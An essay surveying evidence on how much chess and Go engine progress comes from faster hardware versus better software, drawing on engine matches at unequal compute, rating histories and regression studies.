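Stockfish's developers have directly compared adding processors with adding time. In games with one minute per side, Stockfish was 179 points stronger on eight threads than on one. Giving the single thread eight times as long added 218 points, or about 73 per doubling. At that rate, eight threads were equivalent to one thread running 5.5 times as fast. In ten-second games, eight times the time added close to 400 points, or 131 per doubling, but eight threads were again equivalent to one thread running between five and six times as fast.

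In later tests the developers fixed the number of nodes instead of the time. With 64 threads, Stockfish needed about twice as many nodes to play as well as it did with one, though this overhead was smaller in longer games. Threads that share the work search some positions that a single thread would skip, because they start on later moves before the results of earlier ones are known.

Go programs benefit much more from extra cores on one machine than from extra machines. Pachi reached the same strength 21.7 times as fast with 22 cores as with one. Going from 2 machines to 64 added only 200 points against Fuego. On a single machine, the same gain would have taken two doublings of speed in the middle of Pachi's range and four at the top, so 32 times the hardware was equivalent to between 4 and 16 times the speed.

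AlphaGo's results are similar. Silver and colleagues report that the version running on many machines won 77 percent of its games against the single-machine version, a lead of 210 Elo points. It used 176 graphics processors instead of 8, and about 25 times as many ordinary processors. That is about 4.5 doublings of hardware, so each doubling added about 47 points, even in self-play. Both versions used the same trained networks, so the comparison leaves out any gain from more training compute.

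### Why the gains shrink

A chess program's gains from added computing power must shrink eventually, because nothing can play better than perfectly. Kominek puts the highest possible rating near 4,000 on a scale matched to a well-known rating list, and accepts that 4,500 may be reasonable with unbalanced openings. Laskos extended a curve through the Houdini 3 results and got about 4,870. Another forum member added up the gains from Laskos's rule of thumb and got between 4,540 and 4,600. The curve and the rule of thumb both fit the same twelve doublings well, so those results are not enough to determine the ceiling.

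In chess, the effect of the ceiling is hard to separate from the effect of draws. Kominek argues that once both programs make only about one mistake in a thousand moves, nearly every game ends in a draw, because a chess game is too short for a mistake to be likely. If games lasted a million moves, better programs could still win. But Gaviota's results show that draws also become more common well below the ceiling.

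In Go, neither draws nor the ceiling of perfect play can explain the decline. *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues, 2010) reports games on the full board between MoGo and a copy of itself with half as many playouts. The version with more playouts won 90.5 percent of games when its opponent had 1,000 per move, 80.2 percent at 16,000 and 58.5 percent at 256,000, so the gain from doubling fell from 392 Elo points to 243 and then to 60. MoGo was still far from perfect play, since the best programs of the time needed several handicap stones against professionals.

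The cause must therefore lie in the program. Bourki and colleagues found simple positions that MoGo handled badly however long it searched. Many involved a capturing race, in which two groups of stones can each survive only by capturing the other. In one such position, the race was already won and the right move was elsewhere on the board. MoGo always chose a good move with 1,000 playouts, but did so only 58 percent of the time with 30,000. Its playouts misjudged the race, and running more of them reinforced the error. Bourki and colleagues added a separate routine that could solve such races, but it did not reliably help. *Investigating the Limits of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (Huang and Müller, 2013) lists other kinds of position that caused trouble for most MCTS programs, including close endgames.

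These weaknesses limit how much a program can gain from faster hardware. Around 2012, Coulom wrote that the best programs needed about five handicap stones against professionals, a gap of more than 1,000 Elo points. If every doubling of speed had been worth 100 points against people, a computer about a thousand times as fast would have closed most of that gap. Coulom expected that even a millionfold increase, or 20 doublings, would not be enough for Crazy Stone, which implies an average gain of little more than 50 points per doubling at best. If an old program's strength levels off below a new program's, no increase in speed will make them equal, so the compute multiplier has no finite value.

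## Old and new chess programs matched at unequal compute

The most direct way to measure the compute multiplier is to slow down the new program, or give the old one more time, until the two play evenly. The result depends on the level of play, because an old program may gain a lot from extra speed on an old computer but very little on a modern one.

### Two matches instead of one

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano proposed comparing two leading chess programs from very different eras, using a typical computer from each era. In one test, the old program runs on the old computer, and the experimenter looks for the least computing power the new program needs to beat it. In the other, the new program runs on the modern computer, and the experimenter looks for the least computing power the old program needs to win.

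Christiano wanted to separate three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The match on old hardware isolates better software, since features that help only on a large machine give no advantage there. The match on modern hardware measures better software and adaptation together. Dividing the modern multiplier by the old one gives the part due to adaptation, which is a factor of 100 in Christiano's hypothetical example. The speed of the computers is measured separately.

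The match on old hardware probably understates how well a chess program could play on a small computer, because most programmers have stopped optimizing for such machines. Christiano therefore wanted to use whichever modern program plays best on very slow machines, which may not be Stockfish. Larry Kaufman (2020) wrote in *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* that Komodo was stronger than Stockfish at search depths below about ten plies.

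The design also calls for limiting the new program to as much memory as the old computer had and using a third program to check the head-to-head results. Christiano preferred to leave out opening books and endgame tables (databases of solved positions with few pieces) if producing them took more computing power than people could afford at the time. Otherwise the experiment would count gains from later hardware as gains from better programming.

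### Stockfish 8 at the speed of a 1994 computer

Hippke, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, had already done much of the old-hardware half of the comparison. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) reports about 10,000 games among Stockfish 8, slower copies of it, and older programs used to fix the rating scale. Hippke simulated slower computers by limiting the number of nodes searched, then used old benchmark results to convert nodes into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS into the year when a home computer reached that speed.

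On a 2019 PC, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. At 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), its rating dropped to 2,850, roughly Kasparov's rating in 1997. Intel's 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, manages about 70 MIPS. On this estimate, a 1994 desktop computer running Stockfish 8 could have played at the world champion's level.

This is an example of hardware overhang, meaning that existing hardware could support much stronger play if better algorithms were known. Hippke compared Stockfish 8 at each speed with the best PC programs of each year. The overhang was at most two or three orders of magnitude in computing power, or slightly more than ten years. The lower figure fits that span because a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, which take ten years if speed doubles every 18 months. The overhang was smaller on the even slower 386 computers of the 1980s, where the program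 has time for very little search whatever its method.

Hippke estimates that converting computing power into that of old processors introduces an error of perhaps 20 percent and certainly below 50 percent, which is less than one doubling. Hippke puts the error in the dates at up to two years. Memory matters more, because Hippke gave the slowed-down program as much memory as the fast one, far more than a 486 had. Hippke later estimated that memory and related advantages were worth about a factor of two, which agrees fairly well with the Stockfish developers' tests of a much smaller transposition table. Correcting for this would shrink the overhang by a year or two.

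Using slower copies as opponents biases the estimate in the opposite direction. Self-play exaggerates the gain from extra speed and hence the loss from slowing down, so Stockfish 8 may be stronger on a 486 than Hippke's figures suggest.

A forum user ran a similar test using actual slow hardware. Stockfish 6 searched 5,000 nodes per second on a device about as fast for chess as a 50 MHz 486. It played MChess, a program from the early 1990s, which searched 300,000 nodes per second. Stockfish scored 12.5 out of 14. Fourteen games are too few to measure its lead precisely, but the result makes it very likely that MChess needed more than 60 times as many nodes as Stockfish to keep up.

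The overhang measures what the old hardware could have run, which may be much more than programmers in 1994 could have discovered with it. Stockfish 8's developers chose and tuned its rules through enormous numbers of test games on fast computers.

### Deep Blue and later programs

Deep Blue had 30 general-purpose processors and 480 chips designed for chess, and examined about 200 million positions per second. Nobody can now play Stockfish against it, so every comparison relies on ratings or on the records of its games, and both provide little evidence. Hippke's graph places Deep Blue at 2,900 because it narrowly beat a player rated about 2,860, but Hippke calls the figure somewhat arbitrary.

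In *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, Meloni used the program Fruit 2.2.1 as a stand-in. Fruit was rated 2,830 on a computer of the early 2000s, on a scale calibrated with games against people. Meloni gave Fruit the equivalent of that computer's time on a modern PC and played it against Stockfish 13 at various node limits, as part of a series of more than 110,000 games. Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 nodes per move to beat Fruit. Deep Blue would have examined about 36 billion positions in three minutes, its time for one move. The ratio between the two counts, 360,000, is not a compute multiplier, because Deep Blue's chips did far less work per position and many of them repeated each other's searches.

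*Komodo 8: Deep Blue revisited* (Silver, 2014) compares IBM's published logs of the 1997 match with Komodo 8's analysis of the same positions. Deep Blue typically reported depths of 9 to 12 plies, while Komodo reported 23 to 30 when given several minutes on a desktop computer. Yet Komodo's analysis supported several of Deep Blue's moves that grandmasters had criticised. In the fourth game, the grandmaster John Nunn, using the best PC software of 1998, believed that Kasparov had missed a win. Komodo found a defence that the 1998 software had missed, and the logs show that Deep Blue had found the same defence during the game.

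### Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke tested the other half of Christiano's design. He varied the time limits for Stockfish 3, from 2013, and Stockfish 13, from 2021, until the two versions played equally well. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing power as Stockfish 13. Over the same eight years, the speed of a good home processor costing less than $1,000 rose from 10 million to 78 million nodes per second, a factor of about eight.

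Hardware became eight times faster in eight years, which is three doublings. At that rate, faster hardware would have needed about 13 years to provide the factor of 32, or five doublings, that better software provided in eight. The eightfold figure slightly overstates the hardware gain, because the 2021 processor has 16 cores to the 2013 processor's four and Stockfish does not use extra cores at full efficiency.

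All the games lasted about 30 seconds or less, and Hippke assumed without testing that slower games would give the same result. Hippke puts the multiplier between 30 and 35, which seems too narrow a range if each setting had only about a hundred games. A hundred games leave a margin of error of about 50 Elo points either way, and doubling the compute gained Stockfish 3 only about 63 points, so the true multiplier could easily be 20 or 50.

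To check the result in reverse, Hippke allowed 10 million nodes per move for Stockfish 3 and slowed Stockfish 13 until the two were level, at 375,000 nodes, a ratio of 27. This agrees with the figure of 32, but it does not show that adaptation to hardware was unimportant here, because Hippke played only ten games. The other matches were also so fast that both tests probably covered much the same range of node counts.

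Hippke also compared the contributions of hardware and software in Elo points instead of doublings. Stockfish 3 gained 189 points when given eight times the computing power. The two versions were 379 points apart on a rating list with many different programs and 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, which match versions of Stockfish against each other. Hippke concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 percent of the progress and software the rest.

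These percentages overstate hardware's share. Both gaps are between the two versions on comparable computers, so they are gains from software, and the 189 points from hardware are additional. Hardware therefore accounts for 189 of 568 points, or a third, using the rating list's figure, and 23 percent using the Stockfish team's. Counted in doublings, its share is three out of eight, or 38 percent.

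### Rebel 6

Hippke chose Rebel 6, from the mid-1990s, as the older program, mainly because it could be made to work with modern testing software. It lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish on equal terms, which gives only a lower bound on the difference in strength.

When Stockfish 13 was slowed to 20,000 nodes per move, it was about level with Rebel at 16 million. On Hippke's laptop, Stockfish took 0.026 seconds per move and Rebel took 21. Rebel therefore needed about 800 times as much computing time, or 9.6 doublings, to play at that level.

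Hippke later rented a large server and had the two programs play 1,911 games with equal time, about two seconds per move. Rebel drew 18, all as White, and lost the rest. Hippke estimated the gap at 941 Elo points, plus or minus 63. At 70 points per doubling, a common rule of thumb, Rebel would need 13.4 doublings to close it, or about 11,000 times the computing power. It would need more if its gains shrank with each doubling, as Houdini's did. The multiplier for these two programs is therefore 800 when the new one runs very slowly, and probably well over 10,000 when it runs at a normal speed.

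From the same games Hippke calculated that hardware accounted for 23 percent of the progress since the mid-1990s, but the figure is unreliable because it compares ratings based on different time limits. Rebel had a rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium and, judging by the gap to Stockfish, about 2,689 on the server. Hippke was surprised that 200 times the computing power added only 274 points. But the old rating came from tournament games at about three minutes per move, some 85 times longer than Rebel had on the server. If the new processor was 200 times as fast, Rebel did only about twice as much computing per move as before. The two ratings also come from different lists. Neither problem affects the 800-fold multiplier or the 941-point gap.

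### Why the order can reverse

Christiano used further graphs from Hippke to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. He chose Stockfish 8 because later versions contain a neural network, whose training takes a lot of computing power before play begins. With Stockfish 8, a team could have won the 1995 championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. Running the old program on modern hardware would have cut the cost of the necessary computing by far more than a factor of 1,000. Software therefore contributed 5.6 doublings and hardware well over ten. Christiano concluded that, by this measure, software progress was several times less important than hardware progress.

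The order reverses when the goal is to match the best programs of 2015. Fritz cannot reach that level with any practical amount of computing power, so almost all of the improvement has to come from the better program.

Both statements are correct because they concern different parts of the old program's curve. In 1995 Fritz still gained a good deal from each doubling of computing power, so a modest number of doublings made up for its weaker methods. Twenty years later, on faster computers, it was on the flatter part of its curve, where each doubling added less. Rebel's figures of 800 and 10,000 show the same pattern at two levels of play.

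A commenter replied to Christiano with a rough formula for the change over time. Leaving out all constants, suppose that a program's rating is

rating = log(log(compute)) + t

where t is time, the second term stands for better software, and the double logarithm stands for diminishing returns to speed. If computing power grows exponentially with time, log(compute) equals t, and the rating rises at a rate of

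1/t + 1

The 1/t term comes from hardware and the 1 from software. Hardware contributes more before t = 1 and software contributes more afterwards, although neither has changed pace. The formula assumes steady software progress without explaining it, and the commenter offered it only as a guess. But it shows how the same historical record can support opposite rankings of hardware and software, depending on the period.

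Christiano's factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which would take about 11 years if hardware speed doubled every two years, or about eight and a half if it doubled every 18 months. With a 2016 program, computers would have reached the strength of the 1995 champion that much earlier. This agrees with Hippke's overhang of about ten years, which is expected because both estimates rely on Hippke's measurements of Stockfish 8.

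### Matches between other programs

*Komodo 8: the smartphone vs desktop challenge* (Silver, 2014) describes a match that Albert Silver set up after hearing a grandmaster claim that the progress of the previous ten years was entirely due to faster computers. Komodo 8 ran on a phone, and Deep Shredder 10, a top program of 2006, ran on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two. Silver played only six games because he had to enter every move by hand, and the article appeared on the website of ChessBase, which sells Komodo. Some readers objected that a program from 2006 cannot make full use of a later processor. The result makes it likely that eight years of software progress were worth more than a 50-fold increase in computer speed, but it does not show how much more.

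In a test reported in *Some fun with Komodo 8*, Komodo 8 scored 48 percent in 100 games against Shredder 6, a program from 2002, with both searching ten plies. Komodo examined about 64,000 nodes on average and Shredder 2.3 million, and Shredder also took twice as long per node. Shredder therefore needed 70 to 80 times as much computing time, or just over six doublings, for a nearly equal result. If hardware speed doubled every two years, it rose by about the same factor in the 12 years between the programs.

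The multipliers get much larger when the newer program is a recent version of Stockfish. In *tests of stockfish1.9.1 against new stockfish with a single core*, Kominek compared Stockfish 17.1 (2025) with version 1.9.1 (2010). At about 8,000 nodes per move, the new version was as strong as the old one at 4 million, a multiplier of about 500. At about 32,000 nodes, the old version needed 256 million to match it, a multiplier of about 8,000. Kominek read these figures from curves because direct matches would have taken too long.

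The new program's computing power rose only fourfold between the two comparisons, but the multiplier rose sixteenfold. The multiplier therefore grew faster than in the formula for alpha-beta search, where it rises in proportion to the number of nodes. Kominek reached a similar conclusion in Uri Blass's thread *new stockfish with 10n nodes per move against stockfish1.9.1*. Blass proposed giving the new version 10n nodes per move and the old one 10n², so the old version's node advantage grows with n. Kominek projected an even match at n = 1,000 (10,000 nodes against 10 million) and a growing lead for the new version beyond that.

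Under Christiano's definition, the sixteenfold difference would count as adaptation to hardware. Meloni's tests suggest that one source of it is the neural network in Stockfish 13. The network was no better than the older evaluation function below about 700 nodes per move, but at very high node counts it matched the older function's strength with a sixteenth of the nodes. Some of the difference may not be due to adaptation, however, if the old version had little room left to improve.

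### A modern program at 100 nodes per second

In 2020, people disagreed about whether a chess program could play at grandmaster level on very slow hardware. *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (Alayan, 2020) quotes a comment by Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, that he was certain no program could reach 2,700 Elo at 2,000 nodes per second. Hyatt argued that modern programs prune so heavily that they must search very deeply to make up for what they miss. Another forum user predicted that Stockfish would never play at grandmaster level at 100 nodes per second.

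A player called EvilNalu later tested this with a Raspberry Pi Zero, a tiny computer with roughly the processor of a cheap phone from fifteen years earlier. On this machine, Stockfish 17.1 searched 2,200 nodes per second and easily beat a version of Fritz that had drawn a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Chess Engines Diary's *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (2025) reprints the account.

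To get a closer match, EvilNalu slowed the little computer to 1,600 nodes per second and gave it a thirtieth of its opponent's time, equivalent to about 50 nodes per second. The opponent was now Stockfish 1.0, running on a desktop processor at 1.8 million nodes per second. Stockfish 1.0 had performed about 50 rating points better than Fritz in a 100-game match, so EvilNalu rated it at 2,850. Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 out of 100, and 59.5 with twice the time.

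The two versions would therefore have been evenly matched with the new one searching about 75 nodes per second, which makes the multiplier in nodes about 24,000. The new version does more work per node, and on EvilNalu's machines it searched about 35 percent as many nodes per second as Stockfish 6. If the same ratio holds for Stockfish 1.0, the multiplier in computing time is closer to 8,000. That is 13 doublings, or 26 years of hardware progress at one doubling every two years, compared with the roughly 16 years between the two programs.

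The ratings are less certain than the multiplier, because they depend on a single match between Fritz and Kramnik, and a human player might exploit weaknesses that another program would not. EvilNalu noted that Stockfish 17.1 often got good positions and then overlooked simple tactics when short of time. Hippke had expected little further improvement on very slow machines, but if both sets of ratings are roughly right, the computing power needed for world champion strength has fallen by another factor of 20 to 30 since Stockfish 8. The experiment does not include the latest version, Stockfish 19, which NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) lists as released in September 2026.

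Most of the comparisons in the table come from forum posts by hobbyists, who used different time limits and seldom published their games. Differences of a factor of two or three between rows therefore mean little.

| Old program | New program | Compute multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz (1995) | Stockfish 8 (2016) | about 50 | Hippke's graphs, at the strength of the 1995 champion |
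| Rebel 6 (mid-1990s) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | about 800 | Match with Stockfish at 20,000 nodes per move |
| Shredder 6 (2002) | Komodo 8 (2014) | 70 to 80 | 100 games at ten plies |
| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) | Komodo 8 (2014) | probably above 50 | Six games |
| Stockfish 1.0 (2008) | Stockfish 17.1 (2025) | about 24,000 in nodes, perhaps 8,000 in time | Two 100-game matches |
| Stockfish 1.9.1 (2010) | Stockfish 17.1 (2025) | 500 to 8,000 in nodes | Kominek's curves |
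| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | about 32 | Very fast games |

### Who gets the credit for adaptation

A large multiplier does not show how much of the progress is due to programmers, because some methods became useful only when computers grew faster. In 2010 Hyatt and Don Dailey, who was then developing Komodo, argued about this at length in the forum thread *harware vs software advances*. They also disagreed about how much faster computers had become since 1995.

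Dailey started from an old program, Rebel, which ran 55 times as fast on a recent laptop as on a 90 MHz Pentium. The fastest desktop processor was about twice as fast as the laptop, so Dailey settled on a factor of 100 for a single core. Hyatt looked at Crafty, which had searched 30,000 nodes per second in 1995 and now searched nearly 30 million on an eight-core machine, a factor of about 1,000. With one core of a newer processor, Hyatt's factor was 167. A factor of 100 is about 6.6 doublings, and a factor of 1,000 is about 10.

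Most of the disagreement was about whether to credit hardware or software for the speed gained by adapting a program to new processors. Dailey objected that Crafty's code had changed so much in fifteen years that its speed no longer measured hardware alone. Hyatt replied that an old program cannot use new hardware properly, and that speed gained by rewriting code to suit a new processor should be credited to the hardware. He also did not count searching on several cores as new software, because he had written a program that won the world championship with two processors in 1983. Dailey thought that this left programmers almost nothing to take credit for.

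The argument returned in 2025, in *The future of computer chess*. A forum user had played Fruit 2.1, one of the best programs of 2005, against a 2020 version of Stockfish that had no neural network. Fruit had a thousand times as much time and still lost heavily. The programmer Christopher Whittington objected that much of Stockfish's advantage came from methods that need large amounts of memory, or that build up knowledge about a position during the first milliseconds of a very fast search. Whittington thought most of the progress happened because hardware allowed it. Thorsten Czub proposed a stricter test, under which a modern method would count as better software only if it fit in the 64 kilobytes of program storage and 8 kilobytes of working memory of an early-1990s chess computer.

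Some modern programs are small enough to meet the size limit in this challenge. One contributor pointed to ice4, which fits in 4,096 bytes and still rates 3,151 on a list of chess programs, and to Minifish, a complete chess program with a neural network that compresses to less than 64 kilobytes. But both run on modern processors, with far more speed and working memory than the old machines had, and Czub's test would require somebody to rewrite a modern program for a 5 MHz chip. Blass guessed that such a program could rate at least 200 points above the 1,950 that the best program on such a chip had achieved, but he doubted that anyone would do the work unpaid.

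## Rating histories divided between hardware and software

A match between an old program and a new one compares only two points in time, but rating lists cover decades. Several researchers have used these lists to divide the progress over that time between hardware and software. The simplest method is to estimate how many rating points faster hardware should have added over a period, subtract them from the best programs' total gain, and credit the rest to software.

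In 2013, Grace divided the rating gains of chess and Go programs between hardware and software. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs by about one handicap stone a year over three decades. In both games the evidence was consistent with hardware causing around half of the progress, though the chess estimates were very noisy. Across six fields, including number factoring and machine learning, Grace put the gains from better algorithms at 50 to 100 percent of the gains from hardware, which would make software's share of the total between a third and a half. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats this range "with low confidence".

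### Fifty points a year in chess

The longest chess record is the rating list of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which tested programs against each other at tournament speed on standard computers. The year-end top rating rose by about 50 points a year between 1985 and 2007. L. Stephen Coles had earlier estimated a rise of about 40 points a year from 1960 to 1994.

The subtraction also requires knowing how often computing power doubled and how many rating points each doubling added. The table shows hardware's share of a gain of 50 points a year under different assumptions.

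| Elo per doubling | Computing power doubles every two years | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 40% |
| 60 | 60% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | more than 100% |

Chess programmers commonly assumed a gain of 60 rating points per doubling of processor speed, and the Belle experiments suggest 77. Estimates of one third, one half and nearly all of the rating improvement lie well within the range.

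In an earlier analysis, the computer chess writers David Levy and Monroe Newborn noted that between 1978 and 1989 the best programs gained about 200 rating points for each extra ply that faster hardware let them search. They took this as support for their estimate that one ply is worth 200 points. But it supports that estimate only if software contributed almost nothing in those eleven years, which Grace considers implausible.

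Rating lists that hold hardware constant measure software progress more directly. The Computer Chess Ratings List (CCRL) adjusts thinking time so that every game is equivalent to 40 moves in 40 minutes on one particular processor. In 2013 its best program, Komodo, was rated 256 points above Rybka 1.1, the best of 2006, on the same number of processors, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone. But almost all of the gain came in one jump in 2008, so seven years is too short to give a reliable long-term rate.

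### The Swedish list's new computers

In 2008 the SSDF moved from a 1.2 GHz processor to a four-core 2.4 GHz processor, and from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Because several things changed at once, Grace used comparisons from the CCRL to separate their effects. Each doubling of the number of processors added 30 to 60 points, so four cores instead of one should add 60 to 120. The 64-bit system should add about 30 more. That leaves at most 30 points, and possibly none, for the doubling in clock speed.

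The top of the Swedish list rose by much more than 120 points because Deep Rybka 3 took the lead at the same time. Two other lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped when this program appeared. The Swedish jump exceeded theirs by roughly 120 points, which matches the average program's gain. This suggests that new hardware and new software each contributed a large part of the rise, although someone looking only at the Swedish list could have credited all of it to either.

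Jumps of this size were rare. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds that the one in 2008 was worth about four years of progress at the usual rate, and that the Swedish record contains no jump worth ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Many small software improvements would produce the same smooth curve, so smooth progress does not show that hardware was responsible.

### Changes to the rating scales

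Ratings can also rise or fall because the people who run a list change its scale. The SSDF linked its old and new computers by playing games between them, but it also tried to keep its ratings in line with human ones. According to a history quoted in a forum thread, *Real engine ELO* (De Billoëz, 2026), the SSDF lowered the whole list several times between 1985 and 1989, by a total of about 180 points, and by another 100 in 2000. Those 100 points equal two years of progress at the usual rate. A history that joins the ratings as the SSDF printed them each year would therefore understate how much the programs improved. On another list, all the top programs dropped by about 200 points at the start of 2012, although the old software still played as well as before.

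The size of a rating gain also depends on the speed of the games. De Billoëz started the thread because Stockfish 17.1 rated almost 3,800 on the CCRL's list for fast games and about 3,600 on its list for slower ones. Kominek replied that faster games produce more mistakes, which widens the rating gaps between programs, so neither list is wrong.

Kominek also found that a rating scale can be misleading when too few games connect its parts. In a 2023 experiment, different versions of Stockfish played each other at up to about 262,000 nodes per move. Above that level, each version played only copies of itself at other node counts. Stockfish 10 and 11 climbed past 4,000 points, while versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off around 3,600. Yet Kominek expected version 15.1 to beat version 10 heavily if both searched the same large number of nodes. The newer versions could always draw from some of the starting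 positions, which limited how far a copy searching more nodes could pull ahead of one searching fewer. Subtracting a hardware gain measured in self-play from a rise on a public rating list can therefore give the wrong figure for the software gain, even if every game result is correct.

### One stone a year in Go

The early record of Go programs' strength comes largely from the Ing Cup, a computer tournament that ran until 2000. Its winner could challenge strong young players, rated at about 6 dan, for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. The handicap at which programs could win fell by slightly less than one stone a year on average. It dropped from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not change during one three-year period. The handicaps were set in steps of two stones, so the results could not show smaller improvements.

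Grace found no readily available data on the hardware or thinking time used in these games, so nobody can directly subtract hardware's contribution from the results. Later evidence has a similar problem. Zen19, one of the best programs of its time, gained about one dan a year on the KGS server between 2009 and 2013. But programs there could run on any computer, and their owners tended to use better ones for important events.

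The estimate of one half therefore depends on how many Elo points a stone is worth and on scaling experiments, in which a doubling added around 100 Elo points in the middle of a program's range and less at the top. The next table gives hardware's share of an improvement of one stone a year.

| Value and pace of doublings | Stone worth 100 Elo | Stone worth 230 Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points, every two years | 50% | 22% |
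| 100 points, every 18 months | 67% | 29% |
| 50 points, every two years | 25% | 11% |

Hardware explains half of a steady gain of one stone a year if a stone and a doubling of computing power are each worth 100 rating points and computing power doubles every two years. The figure of 100 points per stone fits the weak Go programs of the 1990s. By 2013 the best programs had reached strong amateur level, where a stone between human players is worth about 230 points. At that level, hardware would explain less than a third of the same yearly gain.

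Applying these scaling results to the whole period is even more doubtful. They come from MoGo, FatMan and Pachi, which all use Monte Carlo methods and can turn any extra time into more playouts. For most of the three decades, until 2006, the leading programs relied mainly on handwritten rules and patterns. Such a program may gain little from a faster computer once it has applied its rules. If so, hardware's direct share before 2006 was much smaller than half, although faster computers later made Monte Carlo search practical.

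### Strength plotted against computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used regression instead of subtraction. They collected the ratings and computing power of individual programs and fitted a straight line of the form

Elo rating = a + b × log10(computing power)

The chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that. The Go data begin in 1990 because few earlier figures for computing power survive.

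| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the regression | 31 | 104 |
| Elo per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Elo per doubling | 73 | 74 |
| Share of variation explained | 88% | 49% |
| Yearly growth in computing power | 38% | 95% |
| Yearly gain in Elo | 38 | 84 |

Thompson and colleagues treat the share of variation in strength that computing power explains as its contribution to progress, which leaves only 12 percent in chess for everything else, including better algorithms. But the share explained measures how closely the programs lie to the fitted line. In Go, programs with similar hardware differed widely in strength, so the share is low. Multiplying the line's slope by the growth in computing power gives a different estimate, with computing power accounting for about 71 of the 84 points gained each year, or 85 percent.

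The greater difficulty is that computing power and software both improved over time, and the regression has no term for the date. Suppose that a doubling of computing power is really worth b points, that computing power doubles g times a year, and that better software adds s points a year. If both grow steadily, the slope of the line will be

b + s/g

points per doubling. The second term is software progress that the regression credits to hardware. Suppose hardware doubles every two years (g = 0.5), each doubling is worth 40 points, and software adds 30 points a year. Over 20 years, hardware contributes 400 points and software 600. The regression finds 100 points per doubling and a perfect fit, with nothing left for software to explain.

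The chess result of 73 points per doubling could have arisen in this way. Computing power that grows 38 percent a year doubles about 0.47 times a year. If each doubling actually added 41 points and software added 15 points a year, the slope would be the same, but hardware would account for 56 percent of progress. Comparing programs that ran on very different computers in the same year, such as Deep Blue and the PC programs of 1997, could help separate the two effects.

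Thompson and colleagues defend a causal reading by citing experiments in which extra computing power improved performance, and the large sums developers spent on hardware. Both are good evidence that hardware helps, but neither shows that each doubling adds 73 points. Thompson and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion than in the regression, because they credit computing power together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

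They also related changes in Elo to changes in computing power, to remove the trend the two share. In Go the estimate fell slightly, from 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power to 209. In chess it fell from 242 to 93, with a standard error of 55, and changes in computing power explained 3 percent of the variation. The chess test is too noisy to settle much, because its typical error was almost 1,800 points, about the difference between a beginner and a world champion. The Go result is stronger evidence, but new methods and much bigger computers sometimes arrived together, as with AlphaGo, and this test cannot separate their effects.

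The measure of computing power also rises with higher spending, as when MoGo used a supercomputer in 2008. In chess, it rises with faster code too, because the study counted positions per second.

### How much testing improves Stockfish

Rating histories can also be compared with research effort. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied how software progress in Stockfish responds to research effort, using 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the network of volunteers' computers on which the developers try out changes.

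Their model comes from the economics of growth. Let A be the program's efficiency, meaning how little computing power it needs for a given strength, and let I be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

where θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much more effort speeds up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the program improves. The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. Doubling the number of tests would raise the rate of progress by about 31 percent, and each doubling of efficiency would lower it by about 28 percent.

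Erdil and colleagues estimate the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort, at 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15. This means that if effort grows by 10 percent a year, efficiency will eventually grow by about 8 percent a year. Their model allows for random variation and sudden jumps, such as the arrival of the neural network in 2020. A cruder method, dividing the annual growth in efficiency (55 percent) by the annual growth in testing (23 percent), gives a much higher figure of 2.4, but it assumes that both had settled into steady exponential growth.

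The standard error leaves out an important source of uncertainty, the rate used to convert ratings into efficiency. Erdil and colleagues used about 99 points per doubling, which matches the value of small speedups in games with a minute per side. *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), which reproduces the developers' test data, gives 1.43 points for a 1 percent speedup in such games and 2.10 in ten-second games. The higher figure corresponds to 146 points per doubling and would reduce the returns from 0.825 to 0.56. Stockfish's developers measured 73 points per doubling over an eightfold increase in time, which would raise the returns to 1.12.

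It is also uncertain whether more testing caused the progress. The link between the two is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but volunteers may donate more computing time when the program is improving quickly. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this.

If testing causes progress, some of the gains that a rating history attributes to software also depend on hardware. For Stockfish 15, the developers used processor time donated by volunteers to test nearly 13,000 changes, and kept the best 200.

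### Recent gains on the same hardware

Stockfish's developers compare versions on the same computers, so none of the measured gain comes from faster hardware. The largest recent improvement came from a neural network. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reports an estimated gain of about 130 points over version 11.

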